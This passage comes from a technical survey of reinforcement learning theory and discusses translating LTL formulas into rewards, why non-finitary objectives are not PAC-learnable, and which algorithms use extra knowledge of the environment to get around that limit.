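Two well-known methods for converting LTL formulas into rewards may seem to contradict these results. Both first turn the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run visits certain marked states infinitely often. The automaton is deterministic except that it may have to guess, for example, when the "always" part of "eventually always a" has begun. The guess becomes an extra action for the agent.

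Hahn and colleagues introduced their scheme partly because an earlier method, which took its rewards directly from the pairs of a Rabin automaton, could miss the best policy. In their scheme, the run ends with probability 1 − λ after each visit to a marked state, and the agent tries to make the run end. A run with infinitely many marked visits ends with probability 1, while one with only n ends with probability 1 − λ^n, which goes to zero as λ approaches 1. As Alur and colleagues summarize the result, every environment has a threshold below 1, and for every λ above it, the best policy for ending the run is also the best for the formula.

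But the threshold depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the robot's shelter floods with probability 0.001 at each step, and every dry step counts as a marked visit. With λ = 0.99, the run ends before the flood with probability 0.91, although the true satisfaction probability is 0. The discounted safety reward above gives the same figure, because ending a run at random has the same effect as discounting. To rank the shelter below a jump that succeeds half the time, λ has to be above about 0.999, or above about 0.999999 if the flood probability is one in a million per step.

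*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors. In a marked state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. Everywhere else, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which has to approach 1 faster than γ_B. For example, γ_B could be 0.99 and γ could be 0.9999. An endless run through marked states then has a return of 1, and time spent elsewhere reduces the return only slightly.

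Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, and they state that the method works in an arbitrary unknown MDP. This holds in the limit, but for any fixed γ there are environments in which the values are badly wrong. In the hard pair, the waiting state is not marked, so the table's γ = 0.9999 column gives the value of the perfect policy. That value is 0.50 for p = 0.0001 and 0.0099 for p = 0.000001, while the satisfaction probability is 1 in both cases.

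The theorems for both schemes guarantee that a good enough parameter exists for each fixed environment, but a PAC learner would need a parameter that can be chosen before the environment is known. Yang and colleagues note that the critical parameter in each scheme depends on the transition probabilities, and that this agrees with their theorem. According to Alur and colleagues, practitioners set λ to a large default value. They may well get good policies this way, but they cannot tell from the formula and the size of the MDP whether the value is large enough.

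### A translation that always preserves optimality

Le and colleagues found a translation that needs no such parameter. For every omega-regular property, including every LTL formula, they construct a reward machine with limit-average rewards whose optimal policies are also optimal for the property, whatever the transition probabilities are.

In the first case, we know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. We combine the environment with a Rabin automaton for the formula. With probability 1, a run of the combined system eventually settles in an end component, a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. The run satisfies the formula if this component is accepting.

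A reward of 1 for every step in an accepting component would not be enough. Suppose a robot has to visit a charging station infinitely often. From the dock it can stay or drive to the station, from which it returns to the dock. The dock and the station together form an accepting component, but a robot that stayed at the dock forever would also collect 1 at every step, without ever visiting the station.

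Le and colleagues therefore prescribe exactly one action in each state of the component, so that the robot drives to the station and back. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the robot first deviates from the prescription, and 0 from then on. The robot can then average 1 only if it settles into the prescribed behaviour and so visits the station infinitely often.

This construction avoids the problem in Theorem 3 because the reward does not depend on how often the robot charges. Even if the station is 10,000 steps away, the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step of the trip. To do this, the machine has to read the states and actions as well as the labels, so it has to be built for a particular set of states and actions.

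If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine must also record every transition that has occurred so far, and it computes the prescription as if no others existed. If the robot deviates, the rewards stop, but they can resume when a new transition occurs, since that may change the prescription. There are only finitely many transitions, so the record eventually stops growing. With probability 1, it then contains every possible outcome of the actions that the robot keeps taking, and the prescription is correct for the part of the environment where the robot has settled.

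Le and colleagues prove two inequalities. A policy's average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability, and for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability. The best average reward therefore equals the best satisfaction probability, and a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. So the translation is robust with ε' = ε in every environment. This does not contradict Theorem 8, because limit-average reward is not a robust objective.

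The platform example shows why the translation still gives no PAC guarantee. Suppose the robot stands still and slips into the water with probability 0.001 at each step. Until it slips, the only transition on the list is from the platform to itself, so the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first. When the robot slips, a new transition is added to the list, the platform no longer counts as a place where the robot can stay forever, and the rewards stop. The long-run average reward is therefore 0, which is correct. But a learner that watched the robot for 500 steps would probably have seen the same rewards as on a platform where it could never slip.

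The machine can also be very large. If one knows which transitions are possible, it is about as large as the Rabin automaton. Otherwise it needs a separate state for each set of transitions that might have occurred. For the simple hard pair and an automaton with two states, the combined system has 36 conceivable transitions and therefore about 69 billion sets of transitions. Any single run passes through at most 37 of these sets.

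### Convergence in the limit

Le and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for limit-average rewards. In stage k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with discount factor 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

There are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so the best average reward among them exceeds the next best by some gap. When γ is close to 1, the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ is close to the average reward. From some stage on, the allowed error is therefore too small for a suboptimal policy to qualify, and every successful stage returns an exactly optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm, when applied to the reward machine, therefore eventually returns only optimal policies for the LTL formula.

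On the simple hard pair, with the two-state machine from Theorem 2, the accuracy requirement rules out the wrong action from stage 22 onwards if p is 0.0001, and from stage 101 onwards if p is 0.000001.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* presents an algorithm that instead guesses the smallest transition probability. It describes Le and colleagues' result as the only earlier proof of convergence for LTL, but criticizes their method for relying on discount factors unconnected to the environment and for lacking an implementation. Both criticisms are fair, and Le and colleagues report no experiments. The paper also claims, mistakenly, that they prove convergence only in value. Their theorem states that the policies themselves are optimal from some stage on.

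### The four open problems

Alur and colleagues ended up with four open problems. The table gives their current status.

| Problem | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there an optimality-preserving translation from LTL to limit-average reward machines? | Yes, by Le and colleagues |
| 2 | Is there an optimality-preserving step-wise reduction from LTL to limit-average or discounted rewards? | Yes for limit-average rewards, no for discounted rewards |
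| 3 | Is there a robust reduction from LTL to discounted rewards if one new step may use any number of old steps? | No published answer in these papers |
| 4 | Is there a learning algorithm for LTL that converges in the limit? | Yes, by Le and colleagues |

Le and colleagues claim only the answers to Problems 1 and 4. The positive answer to Problem 2 follows from their translation, because combining the environment with the reward machine gives an ordinary reward function. The negative answer for discounted rewards follows from the extension of Theorem 8 described above.

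In Problem 3, a single step of the new MDP could be "wait until the gate opens", which would remove the delay in the hard pair. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* credits Alur and colleagues with ruling out any reduction from reachability to discounted rewards. This overstates their result, because they explicitly leave this case open and extend Theorem 8 only to new steps that each cover a bounded number of old steps.

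However, their proof seems to extend further. Suppose every new step ends with probability 1 in every environment. On the true platform, it almost always ends within some number K of old steps. If η is small enough, K samples are very unlikely to reveal any difference between the true environment and the wrong model, so the transition probabilities of the new MDP still change only slightly. The rest of the proof works as before, and the answer to Problem 3 is no. This argument doesn't cover "Wait until the gate opens" only because that step never ends if the gate never opens, which leaves the new MDP with no next state. A positive answer would therefore have to allow steps that may never end.

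## Why finitary objectives can be learned

To prove the positive half of their theorem, Yang and colleagues use a simple conversion that turns a finitary formula into a reward task lasting a fixed number of steps. They then apply an existing PAC algorithm for such tasks. When a formula is not finitary, no conversion to rewards gives a learner everything it needs for a PAC guarantee.

### Turning the formula into a reward

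Suppose a robot has to stay dry at moments 0, 1 and 2. With a for "dry", the formula is a ∧ X a ∧ X X a. Its horizon H is 3, because those three moments determine whether it holds. The robot starts on a platform in a lake. If it stays there, at the next moment it is still on the platform with probability 0.9 and in the water with probability 0.1. If it climbs onto a rotten ladder, it is certain to be dry at the next moment, but then the ladder breaks and the robot falls in. It cannot get out of the water.

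The conversion has four steps:

1. Compile the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads the labels one at a time until it reaches an accepting or a rejecting state. This one has five states: no dry moments so far, one, two, accept and reject.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment. Each combined state is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state, so there are 3 × 5 = 15 of them. At each step the automaton reads the label of the environment's current state, and the environment moves on.
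3. Pay a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters the accepting state, and 0 at every other step. A run then earns 1 in total if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, so a policy's expected total reward equals its satisfaction probability.
4. End the run after H steps.

Only the last step requires the formula to be finitary. In the smallest automaton for a finitary formula, the only loops are at the accepting and rejecting states. If any other state were on a loop, a run could go round it more than H times without reaching an accepting or rejecting state, which contradicts the definition of H. The longest path to one of these states therefore has H steps, and no reward can come after that.

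One can now find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. The table gives the highest probability of success from each combined state the robot can be in before success or failure is decided.

| Dry moments read so far | On the platform | On the ladder | In the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 (climb) | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0.9 (stay) | – | – |

The best policy, staying once and then climbing, succeeds with probability 0.9. A policy that depends only on the robot's position can't do better than 0.81, because it can't distinguish the first step from the second. In the combined MDP, the policy can also use the automaton's state, which distinguishes the two steps. To use this policy in the original environment, the robot runs the automaton as it acts.

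The printed reward function mistakenly compares the environment's state, rather than the automaton's, with the accepting state. Read literally, it would give a reward of 1 again at every step after acceptance, so runs that the automaton accepts early would receive more reward than others.

### The sample bound

Yang and colleagues use ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates") for the resulting task. Christoph Dann and colleagues introduced this algorithm in *Policy Certificates* (2018). It learns from fixed-length episodes, with a reset to the starting state after each.

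ORLC estimates the transition probabilities from its data and calculates upper and lower confidence bounds on the reward each action can bring. The Stanford AI Lab describes both calculations as versions of value iteration, the backward calculation used for the table above. The upper bound calculation adds a bonus for uncertainty at each step, and the lower bound calculation subtracts a penalty. The agent takes the action with the highest upper bound, so it tries actions that are either good or still uncertain. The lower bounds allow smaller bonuses, which speeds up learning.

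The gap between the two bounds gives a certificate, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as an upper bound on the current policy's loss, calculated from the data so far, that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Dann and colleagues prove how fast the certificates must shrink. A learner can therefore calculate in advance how many episodes to run, run them all, and return the policy with the smallest certificate.

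The number of sampled transitions is at most of the order of

( |S| |A| H³ / ε² + |S|² |A| H⁴ / ε ) × log(1/δ),

leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors. Here |S| is the number of combined states and |A| the number of actions. The factors in the first term have these sources:

- |S| |A| is the number of state-action pairs whose outcomes the learner may have to estimate.
- 1/ε² is the usual price of accuracy, since halving the error of an estimated probability takes four times as many samples.
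- One factor of H converts episodes into transitions. The other two arise because a general reward task can pay up to 1 at every step, so that a loss of ε is only a fraction ε/H of the largest possible total. A finitary formula pays at most 1 altogether, so the bound is probably pessimistic here.

The second term grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/(|S| H). For the robot on the platform with ε = 0.1, the first term is 81,000 and the second is 364,500. For "a holds for 100 steps" in the same environment, the automaton has 102 states and the second term is about 190 trillion. The proof shows that some number of samples is always enough, but the number it gives is of little practical use.

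In a footnote, Yang and colleagues quote Dann and colleagues' bound as |S|² |A| H² / ε² episodes, which does not match the formula in their own main text. The main text's version is more plausible because the footnote's leading term is larger by a factor of |S|, and *Policy Certificates* says that ORLC's bound is minimax-optimal apart from lower-order terms, meaning that no algorithm has a better leading term in the worst case. The theorem holds with either version because both are polynomial.

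The automaton can also be very large. After each letter, what remains to be satisfied is a logical combination of parts of the formula, and n parts have up to 2^(2^n) different combinations, or about 4.3 billion for n = 5. The number of states can therefore be doubly exponential in the formula's length. This doesn't prevent PAC-learnability, because the constants in the polynomial may depend on the formula. Many formulas also need far fewer states. For example, the automaton for "a holds for n steps" needs only n + 2.

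### Why the hard pair does no harm here

Now give the agent in the hard pair a deadline of H steps for reaching h. (Counting the starting moment, the formula's horizon is H + 1.) Even the best policy reaches h in time only if an exit occurs in time, which has probability

1 − (1 − p)^H.

| Exit probability p | H = 100 | H = 10,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
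| One in a million | 0.00010 | 0.010 | 0.63 |

With H = 100 and p = 0.0001, the best policy satisfies the objective with probability about 0.00995, and the worst with probability 0. If ε is 0.01, every policy is ε-optimal, so a learner that has seen no exit can return any policy.

The number of samples can therefore be fixed before p is chosen. Suppose H = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. If p is 0.0001 or less, a mistake lowers the probability of satisfying the objective by at most ε. If p is large enough for a mistake to lower it by more than ε, 16,014 queries reveal an exit with probability at least 0.8. A learner that tosses a coin when it sees no exit then fails with probability at most 0.1. In general, about H × ln(1/(2δ)) / ε queries are enough for every p. This number grows without limit as the deadline H increases.

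The same reasoning applies to errors in a learned model. Suppose that, for every state and action, the estimated distribution over next states misplaces at most a fraction η of the probability. Then the probability of any event in the first H steps differs between the model and the true environment by at most Hη. A policy that is optimal in the model is therefore at most 2Hη worse than the best one in the true environment. The platform example shows that no such bound exists for G dry, which cannot be confirmed after any fixed number of steps.

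The drawback is that events with a probability much below 1/H per step have little effect on the bounded objective. Suppose one shelter never floods and another floods with probability one in a million at each step. Over 100 steps, the second keeps the robot dry with probability 0.9999, so a learner with ε = 0.01 may choose either. Over a million steps, the second shelter floods with probability 0.63. Accounting for this risk requires an H of around a million. Compared with H = 100, this multiplies the first term of ORLC's bound by 10^12 and the second by 10^16, and the larger automaton increases the bound further.

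### Continuous objectives

Some objectives without a strict deadline are also learnable. Discounted objectives, for example, count rewards at every step of an infinite run, and they have PAC algorithms too. Yang, Littman and Carbin explain both deadlines and discounting in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. Their explanation applies to any objective κ that assigns a bounded number to each infinite run.

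The explanation relies on a distance between infinite sequences. If L is the length of the longest prefix that two different sequences w and w′ share, their distance is

d(w, w′) = 2^(−L).

Two runs that first differ at moment 3 share three letters, so their distance is 1/8. An objective is uniformly continuous if runs that are close enough together always have nearly equal values. In terms of prefixes, for every ε > 0 there must be a horizon H such that

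|κ(w) − κ(w′)| ≤ ε whenever w and w′ share their first H letters.

Discounted rewards satisfy this condition because Kearns and Singh's cut-off can serve as H. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 47 steps.

Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, provided that the number of samples only has to be finite and not polynomial. The proof reduces the objective to a task with a finite horizon:

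1. Choose a small ε′ and the corresponding H. For a fixed set of states and actions, define a new objective κ′ that looks only at the first H steps of a run. It continues them in some standard way, such as repeating one state and action forever, and takes the value of κ on the result.
2. Any run shares its first H steps with its standard continuation, so κ and κ′ differ by at most ε′ on every run. The values of any policy under the two objectives therefore also differ by at most ε′.
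3. Treat each history of up to H steps as a separate state, and pay the value of κ′ as a reward at the end. This is an ordinary finite-horizon task, and ORLC can find an ε′-optimal policy for it.
4. That policy is 3ε′-optimal for κ. It loses up to ε′ because ORLC is only approximately right, up to ε′ because κ′ may overrate it, and up to ε′ because κ′ may underrate the best policy. Setting ε′ = ε/3 completes the proof.

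Yang, Littman and Carbin count only 2ε′ in the last step and set ε′ = ε/2. This mistake does not affect the theorem. Their definition of learnability also has its quantifiers in the wrong order, so read literally, it lets the algorithm depend on the environment. The algorithm in the proof does not use the transition probabilities, so it also satisfies the stricter definition with the quantifiers in the right order.

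Treating each history as a state creates far more states than necessary. In an environment with three states and two actions, a horizon of 47 gives more than 10^36 histories. For a finitary LTL formula, the automaton avoids most of this excess by recording only the information needed to decide whether a history satisfies the formula.

### Which LTL formulas are continuous

An LTL formula defines a function that gives each run the value 1 or 0. Suppose this function is uniformly continuous, and take ε = 1/2. Then for some H, any two runs with the same first H letters have values within 1/2 of each other, so their values are equal. The formula is therefore finitary by definition. Conversely, if a formula is finitary, its horizon H works for every ε. So the uniformly continuous formulas are exactly the finitary ones.

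Ordinary continuity is equivalent to uniform continuity here, even though it lets H depend on the run. The space of infinite words over a finite alphabet is compact, and by the Heine–Cantor theorem every continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous. For an LTL formula, continuity means that every run has some prefix that determines whether the run satisfies the formula, and the equivalence follows from the earlier argument using König's lemma.

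Compactness requires a finite alphabet. Suppose the first letter could be any whole number n, and the objective were "a is true at moment n". Every run would have a prefix that settles this objective, but no single H would be large enough for all runs. An MDP has only finitely many states, so this problem can't arise within one environment.

A single discontinuity makes an LTL formula non-finitary. F goal is continuous at every run that reaches the goal, because later events don't affect its value. It is discontinuous only at runs that never reach the goal. Such a run has value 0, but a run that agrees with it for a million steps and then reaches the goal has value 1. G dry is discontinuous only at runs that stay dry forever, and F G a is discontinuous at every run. An uncommittable word is also a point of discontinuity. In the hard pair, the agent produces longer prefixes of that word as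 p shrinks, so its runs get closer to a point where the value jumps.

### Computing the horizon

Continuity guarantees that a suitable H exists, but a learner also has to find it. Yang, Littman and Carbin therefore give a second condition, computability. An objective is computable if some program can read a run letter by letter and print successive approximations of the objective's value on that run, with the n-th within 2^(−n) of the true value.

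Every computable objective is continuous, because the program has to print each approximation after reading only finitely many letters. F goal is discontinuous, so it is not computable in this sense. A finitary formula is computable, because the program can read the first H letters and print the verdict.

The program also provides a way to find H. Start with H = 1 and run the program on every word of length H until it prints an approximation that is accurate enough. If it ever needs a letter beyond the end of the word, increase H by 1 and start again. Compactness guarantees that this search ends. (The printed code sets the accuracy index n to log₂ ε, which is negative for small ε. It should be log₂(2/ε), rounded up.)

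### Reward machines, surrogates and expiring operators

Yang, Littman and Carbin apply the condition to three kinds of objective whose learnability was unknown. The first is the reward machine with discounted rewards. A program can follow the machine for H steps and add up the discounted rewards, and the discount limits the error from ignoring later rewards.

The second kind consists of LTL surrogates, reward schemes that match the formula only in the limit, such as the one by Bozkurt and colleagues. Both of its discount factors are below 1, so late events have little effect on the total reward, and the surrogate is learnable for any fixed values of the factors. However, the agent learns the surrogate rather than the formula.

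Yang, Littman and Carbin state that the same proof works for the scheme by Hahn and colleagues, in which each visit to a marked state ends the run with probability 1 − λ. This is wrong for F h ("eventually reach h"). The waiting state is not marked, so waiting does not reduce a policy's value, and a run that reaches h ends with probability 1 however late it arrives. On the hard pair, the scheme gives every policy exactly its probability of satisfying F h, whatever λ is, so the lower bound for F h also applies to this surrogate. Adding an ordinary discount factor would make the surrogate learnable.

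The third kind is geometric LTL, a logic by Littman and colleagues in which every temporal operator expires at each step with some probability θ. "Eventually goal" is true if the robot reaches the goal before the operator expires, and "always dry" is true if the robot stays dry until then. The value of a run is the probability that the formula is true.

If the robot first reaches the goal at moment k, the value of "eventually goal" is (1 − θ)^k. This is the same as a single reward at the goal with discount factor 1 − θ, so rare exits have little effect on the value in geometric LTL, just as with discounted rewards.

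To show that every geometric formula is continuous, Yang, Littman and Carbin wait for a step at which all its operators expire together. Later events then no longer matter. If the expiry probabilities are θ₁, …, θ_k, the chance that this has not happened within H steps is

(1 − θ₁ × … × θ_k)^H,

which bounds how much the rest of the run can change the value. With ε = 0.1 and one operator that has θ = 0.01, H is 230. With two such operators it is about 23,000, and with three about 2.3 million. The bound is crude, but it suggests that long formulas with slow expiry may be expensive to learn.

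The printed proof omits the "next" operator. In "always, at the next moment, eventually b", with expiring versions of "always" and "eventually", the inner "eventually" may start just after the joint expiry and keep running. The argument then requires a second joint expiry, or more if the formula nests several "next" operators. Joint expiries keep occurring with probability 1, so the result still holds.

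### Learnable objectives that are not continuous

An LTL formula is learnable exactly when it is continuous, but other kinds of objectives can be learnable without being continuous. Yang, Littman and Carbin give an example based on the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep getting longer. Their objective assigns 0 to this sequence and 1 to every other. It is discontinuous because another sequence can match this one for any finite number of steps and still have the value 1.

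If an agent has memory and can choose between a and b at every step, it can count and produce the special sequence deliberately. The argument that no policy in a finite MDP can produce the sequence, and that all policies are therefore equally good, overlooks this. But a policy that depends only on the current state has probability 0 of producing the sequence, because a finite Markov chain can't keep track of ever longer blocks. A learner can return any such policy without sampling, so the objective is still learnable.

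Yang's thesis adds a second example, a computable objective plus a constant that no program can compute. The sum is not computable, but a learner can ignore the constant because it does not change which policies are best. Both examples are artificial, and Yang conjectures that continuity and computability cover most, if not all, of the learnable objectives in the literature.

### Limit PAC-learnability

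For objectives that fail the condition, Yang proposes a weaker guarantee, limit PAC-learnability. Given a finite set Π of deterministic policies, an objective κ is limit PAC-learnable if some sequence of PAC-learnable objectives κ₁, κ₂, … converges to κ in probability under every policy in Π. This means that for any fixed ε > 0, the probability that κₙ and κ differ by more than ε on a run goes to zero as n grows.

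For F h, κₙ can be "reach h within n steps". This differs from F h only on runs that first reach h after step n, and the probability of such runs goes to zero as n grows. The learner finds a policy in Π that is near-optimal for κ₁, then one for κ₂, and so on. Since Π is finite, the values of all its policies under κₙ are eventually close to their values under F h, and from then on the learner's policies are near-optimal for F h within Π.

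The number of stages this takes depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as it does for the earlier algorithms that converge in the limit. On the hard pair with ε = 0.1, a learner comparing "always a1" with "always a2" may return the wrong one until the deadline reaches 1,054 steps if p is 0.0001, or about 105,000 steps if p is 0.000001.

Formulas such as G F check ("run a health check infinitely often") need two cut-offs. The approximation requires that after each of the first n₁ moments there is a check before moment n₂. Yang proves that this converges if n₂ grows faster than n₁, for example with n₁ = n and n₂ = n². If both equaled n, the approximation would require a check at exactly the last moment. A monitor that runs a check every ten steps would pass for one n in ten and fail for the others, so the values would not converge. With suitable cut-offs, every LTL formula is limit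 PAC-learnable.

The restriction to a finite set of policies is essential. Suppose a robot can stand safely on a platform forever or jump into the lake, and let κₙ be "stay dry for the first n moments". The policy "stand still for n steps, then jump" is optimal for κₙ, but it satisfies G dry with probability 0. If all policies were available, the learner could return such a policy at every stage and never improve. A finite set contains only finitely many such policies, so none of them is optimal for κₙ once n is large enough. For LTL, a suitable finite set always exists, because some optimal policy needs no memory beyond the state of the formula's Rabin automaton.

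Le and colleagues' algorithm already converges to optimal policies for every LTL formula, without a finite set chosen beforehand. Yang's notion covers more objectives, such as "reach the goal and then retrace your steps", which LTL cannot express because the path to be remembered has no maximum length. He represents objectives of this kind as nested limits of computable functions. LTL formulas need at most two limits, but some measurable functions cannot be represented with any finite number. Yang's claim that finitely many limits are enough for every measurable objective, except those that depend on a non-computable constant, is therefore too strong.

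## What knowledge of the environment restores

The lower bound on the hard pair grows without limit because the learner has to fix its number of samples before it knows how rare the exit is. Several algorithms have PAC guarantees for "eventually reach the goal", and some have them for every LTL formula, but they take an extra input that describes the environment. On the hard pair, the learner can use any of these inputs to tell roughly how long an exit takes.

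### The smallest transition probability

The simplest such input is p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the MDP. On the hard pair it equals p if p is at most 1/2. The simple learner that tosses a coin when it sees no exit can then calculate in advance how many samples it needs. The number is exactly log(2δ)/log(1 − p_min), rounded up, which is 1,609 for p = 0.001 and δ = 0.1.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, gave the first algorithm that uses only samples to compute lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching a goal. They also showed how to extend it to LTL. A longer version by the same group, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), corrects errors in the original. Besides p_min, the algorithm needs limits on the numbers of states and actions,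 and it takes an enormous number of samples. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, report that on one toy example it would need more than a billion steps before it could change a single estimate.

Ashok and colleagues' own algorithm starts learning much sooner. For each state, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of success. Suppose an action has led to the goal once and to a dead end four times. With an allowed error of 0.1, either frequency could be too high by 0.48. The learner can therefore assume a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 for the dead end, but only 0 for the goal. It treats the remaining 0.68 as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound, so the action's value lies between 0 and 0.68. After 500 samples, the margin of error is below 0.05.

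The learner needs p_min when it seems to be stuck. Suppose a robot has waited at the gate for a long time and the gate has never opened. The upper bound for waiting starts at 1, and as long as waiting seems to lead only to more waiting, it stays at 1. To lower it, the learner has to rule out an exit. If there were one, its probability would be at least p_min, and n samples would all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. The learner can therefore rule out an exit, with error probability at most δ_T, after

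n ≥ log δ_T / log(1 − p_min)

samples. This has the same form as the lower bound for the hard pair, so no method could do much better. In practice δ_T has to be much smaller than δ, because the learner splits δ among all the transitions it might be wrong about. For the hard pair with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, this raises n from 2,302 to about 11,000 for each action.

Ashok and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule of simulations, their algorithm stops with probability 1. It then returns an interval narrower than ε that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains the best success probability. They add that this schedule requires an infeasible number of simulations and is mainly of theoretical interest.

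### Recurrence time and expected distance

Other algorithms take a measure of time as their extra input, such as the ε-recurrence time used by Perez and colleagues. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state eventually settles in a recurrent set, a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. The policy's ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of the policy visits every state of some recurrent set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all such policies.

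On the hard pair, the recurrent sets are {h} and {q}, so the agent has to exit and then stay on one side for one more step. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.001, this gives T = 2,303.

Their algorithm is optimistic. It treats any action that it has tried fewer than k times in a state as if it led straight to success, which draws it towards actions it knows little about. After k tries, it uses the observed frequencies instead. It stops when its current policy can reach only well-sampled actions within T steps. If

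k ≥ ½ × ln(2|S||A|/δ) × (|S|T/ε)²,

the policy it returns is 6ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee is polynomial in T but far from the lower bound. Coming within 0.1 of the best policy on the hard pair with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.1 requires setting ε to 1/60, which makes T about 4,100 and k about 1.3 trillion.

Someone who knows only p_min can bound T with Perez and colleagues' formula, 2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|). For the hard pair with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 18 billion steps instead of 2,303, because it must hold even in environments where the agent needs several rare events in a row.

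Jakub Svoboda and colleagues introduced another measure in 2024, the expected conditional distance. It is the average number of steps an optimal policy takes to reach the goal, counting only runs that reach it. If several policies are optimal, the measure uses the fastest one. On the hard pair, the distance is 1/p.

This measure makes it possible to set a deadline that is long enough not to distort the task. If the expected conditional distance is at most L, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction ε/2 of the successful runs take longer than 2L/ε steps. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, use the slightly longer deadline

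H = 2(L + 1)/ε.

The deadline lowers the best success probability by at most ε/2. A learner whose policy comes within ε/2 of the best probability with the deadline is therefore within ε of the best without it, since removing the deadline cannot lower the policy's success probability. With L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, H is 20,020 steps. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound here, since 2,995 steps would be enough on the hard pair with p = 0.001.

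Asadi and colleagues study games in which a second player tries to keep the first from the goal, which makes the distance harder to define correctly. In their example, the second player can either give the first an 80% chance of winning at once, or stall. While it stalls, the first player wins with probability 0.001 at each step, so the second player is certain to lose if it stalls forever. With a deadline of 100 steps, however, stalling is its best choice. Five natural definitions of the distance give at most 2 in this game, and a deadline based on them would be far too short. Asadi and colleagues' own definition covers every strategy of the second player, including stalling, and gives 1,001.

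Their sample bound grows with L⁷/ε¹⁰, which is already 10³¹ for L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The bound may be this large partly because, in their setting, the two players learn separately and neither sees the other's states.

The table compares these quantities on the hard pair with ε = δ = 0.1.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_min | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| ε-recurrence time | 231 | 2,303 | 2.3 million |
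| Expected conditional distance | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Safe deadline H | 2,020 | 20,020 | 20 million |
| Lower bound on samples | 161 | 1,609 | 1.61 million |

As p approaches zero, p_min does too, and the measures of time grow without limit. All these sample bounds therefore grow without limit on MDPs with three states and two actions, as the theorem requires. The algorithms show that the impossibility depends on the premise that the number of samples may be a function only of ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

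### Knowing which transitions are possible

A learner may know the graph of the environment, meaning which transitions have non-zero probability, but not those transitions' probabilities. On the hard pair, the graph identifies the MDP because a1 can lead to h only in M1, so the learner needs no samples.

A small change to the pair removes this advantage. As before, the agent leaves the waiting state with probability p at each step, but now either action can lead to either side:

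| | Leaving with a1 leads to | Leaving with a2 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| M1′ | h with probability 0.9, q with 0.1 | h with probability 0.1, q with 0.9 |
| M2′ | h with probability 0.1, q with 0.9 | h with probability 0.9, q with 0.1 |

Both MDPs have the same graph. The best policy in M1′ always takes a1, the best policy in M2′ always takes a2, and each succeeds with probability 0.9.

For any policy, let x be the probability that it is taking a1 when it exits. This probability is the same in both MDPs, because nothing before the exit distinguishes them. The policy reaches h with probability 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) in M1′ and 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) in M2′. These probabilities again add up to 1. To be ε-optimal in both MDPs, a policy would need at least 0.9 − ε in each, or 1.8 − 2ε in total. This is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.4, so no policy is then ε-optimal in both.

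The rest of the proof works as before, so the learner still needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples, even if it knows the graph.

The labels from uncommittable words work here too, because a run still satisfies the formula if it exits to the goal side and violates it otherwise. So knowing the graph doesn't make any non-finitary formula PAC-learnable.

But knowing the graph helps the learner decide when to stop. On the variant pair, it knows that an exit exists, so it can keep taking a1 until it has seen, say, three exits. If it also knows the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, it can pick the MDP that fits at least two of the three exits, with error probability 0.028. For p = 0.001, this takes 3,000 samples on average. Nobody can bound the number in advance, but the learner stops with probability 1.

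If the learner doesn't know the graph, no stopping rule can be reliable in every environment. In a third MDP, M0, the agent can never leave the waiting state, so no policy can reach h and every policy is optimal. If a learner always stops eventually, then for some n it stops in M0 within n samples with probability at least 0.9. When p is small enough, n samples from M1 or M2 reveal no exit with probability at least 0.99. In both M1 and M2, the learner then stops without having seen an exit with probability at least 0.89. Whatever policy it returns is bad in one of them, so it fails in M1 or M2 with probability at least 0.44.

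*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with a coin. Somebody who keeps tossing a coin that can land heads will eventually get heads, but no finite number of tails proves that a coin can't land heads.

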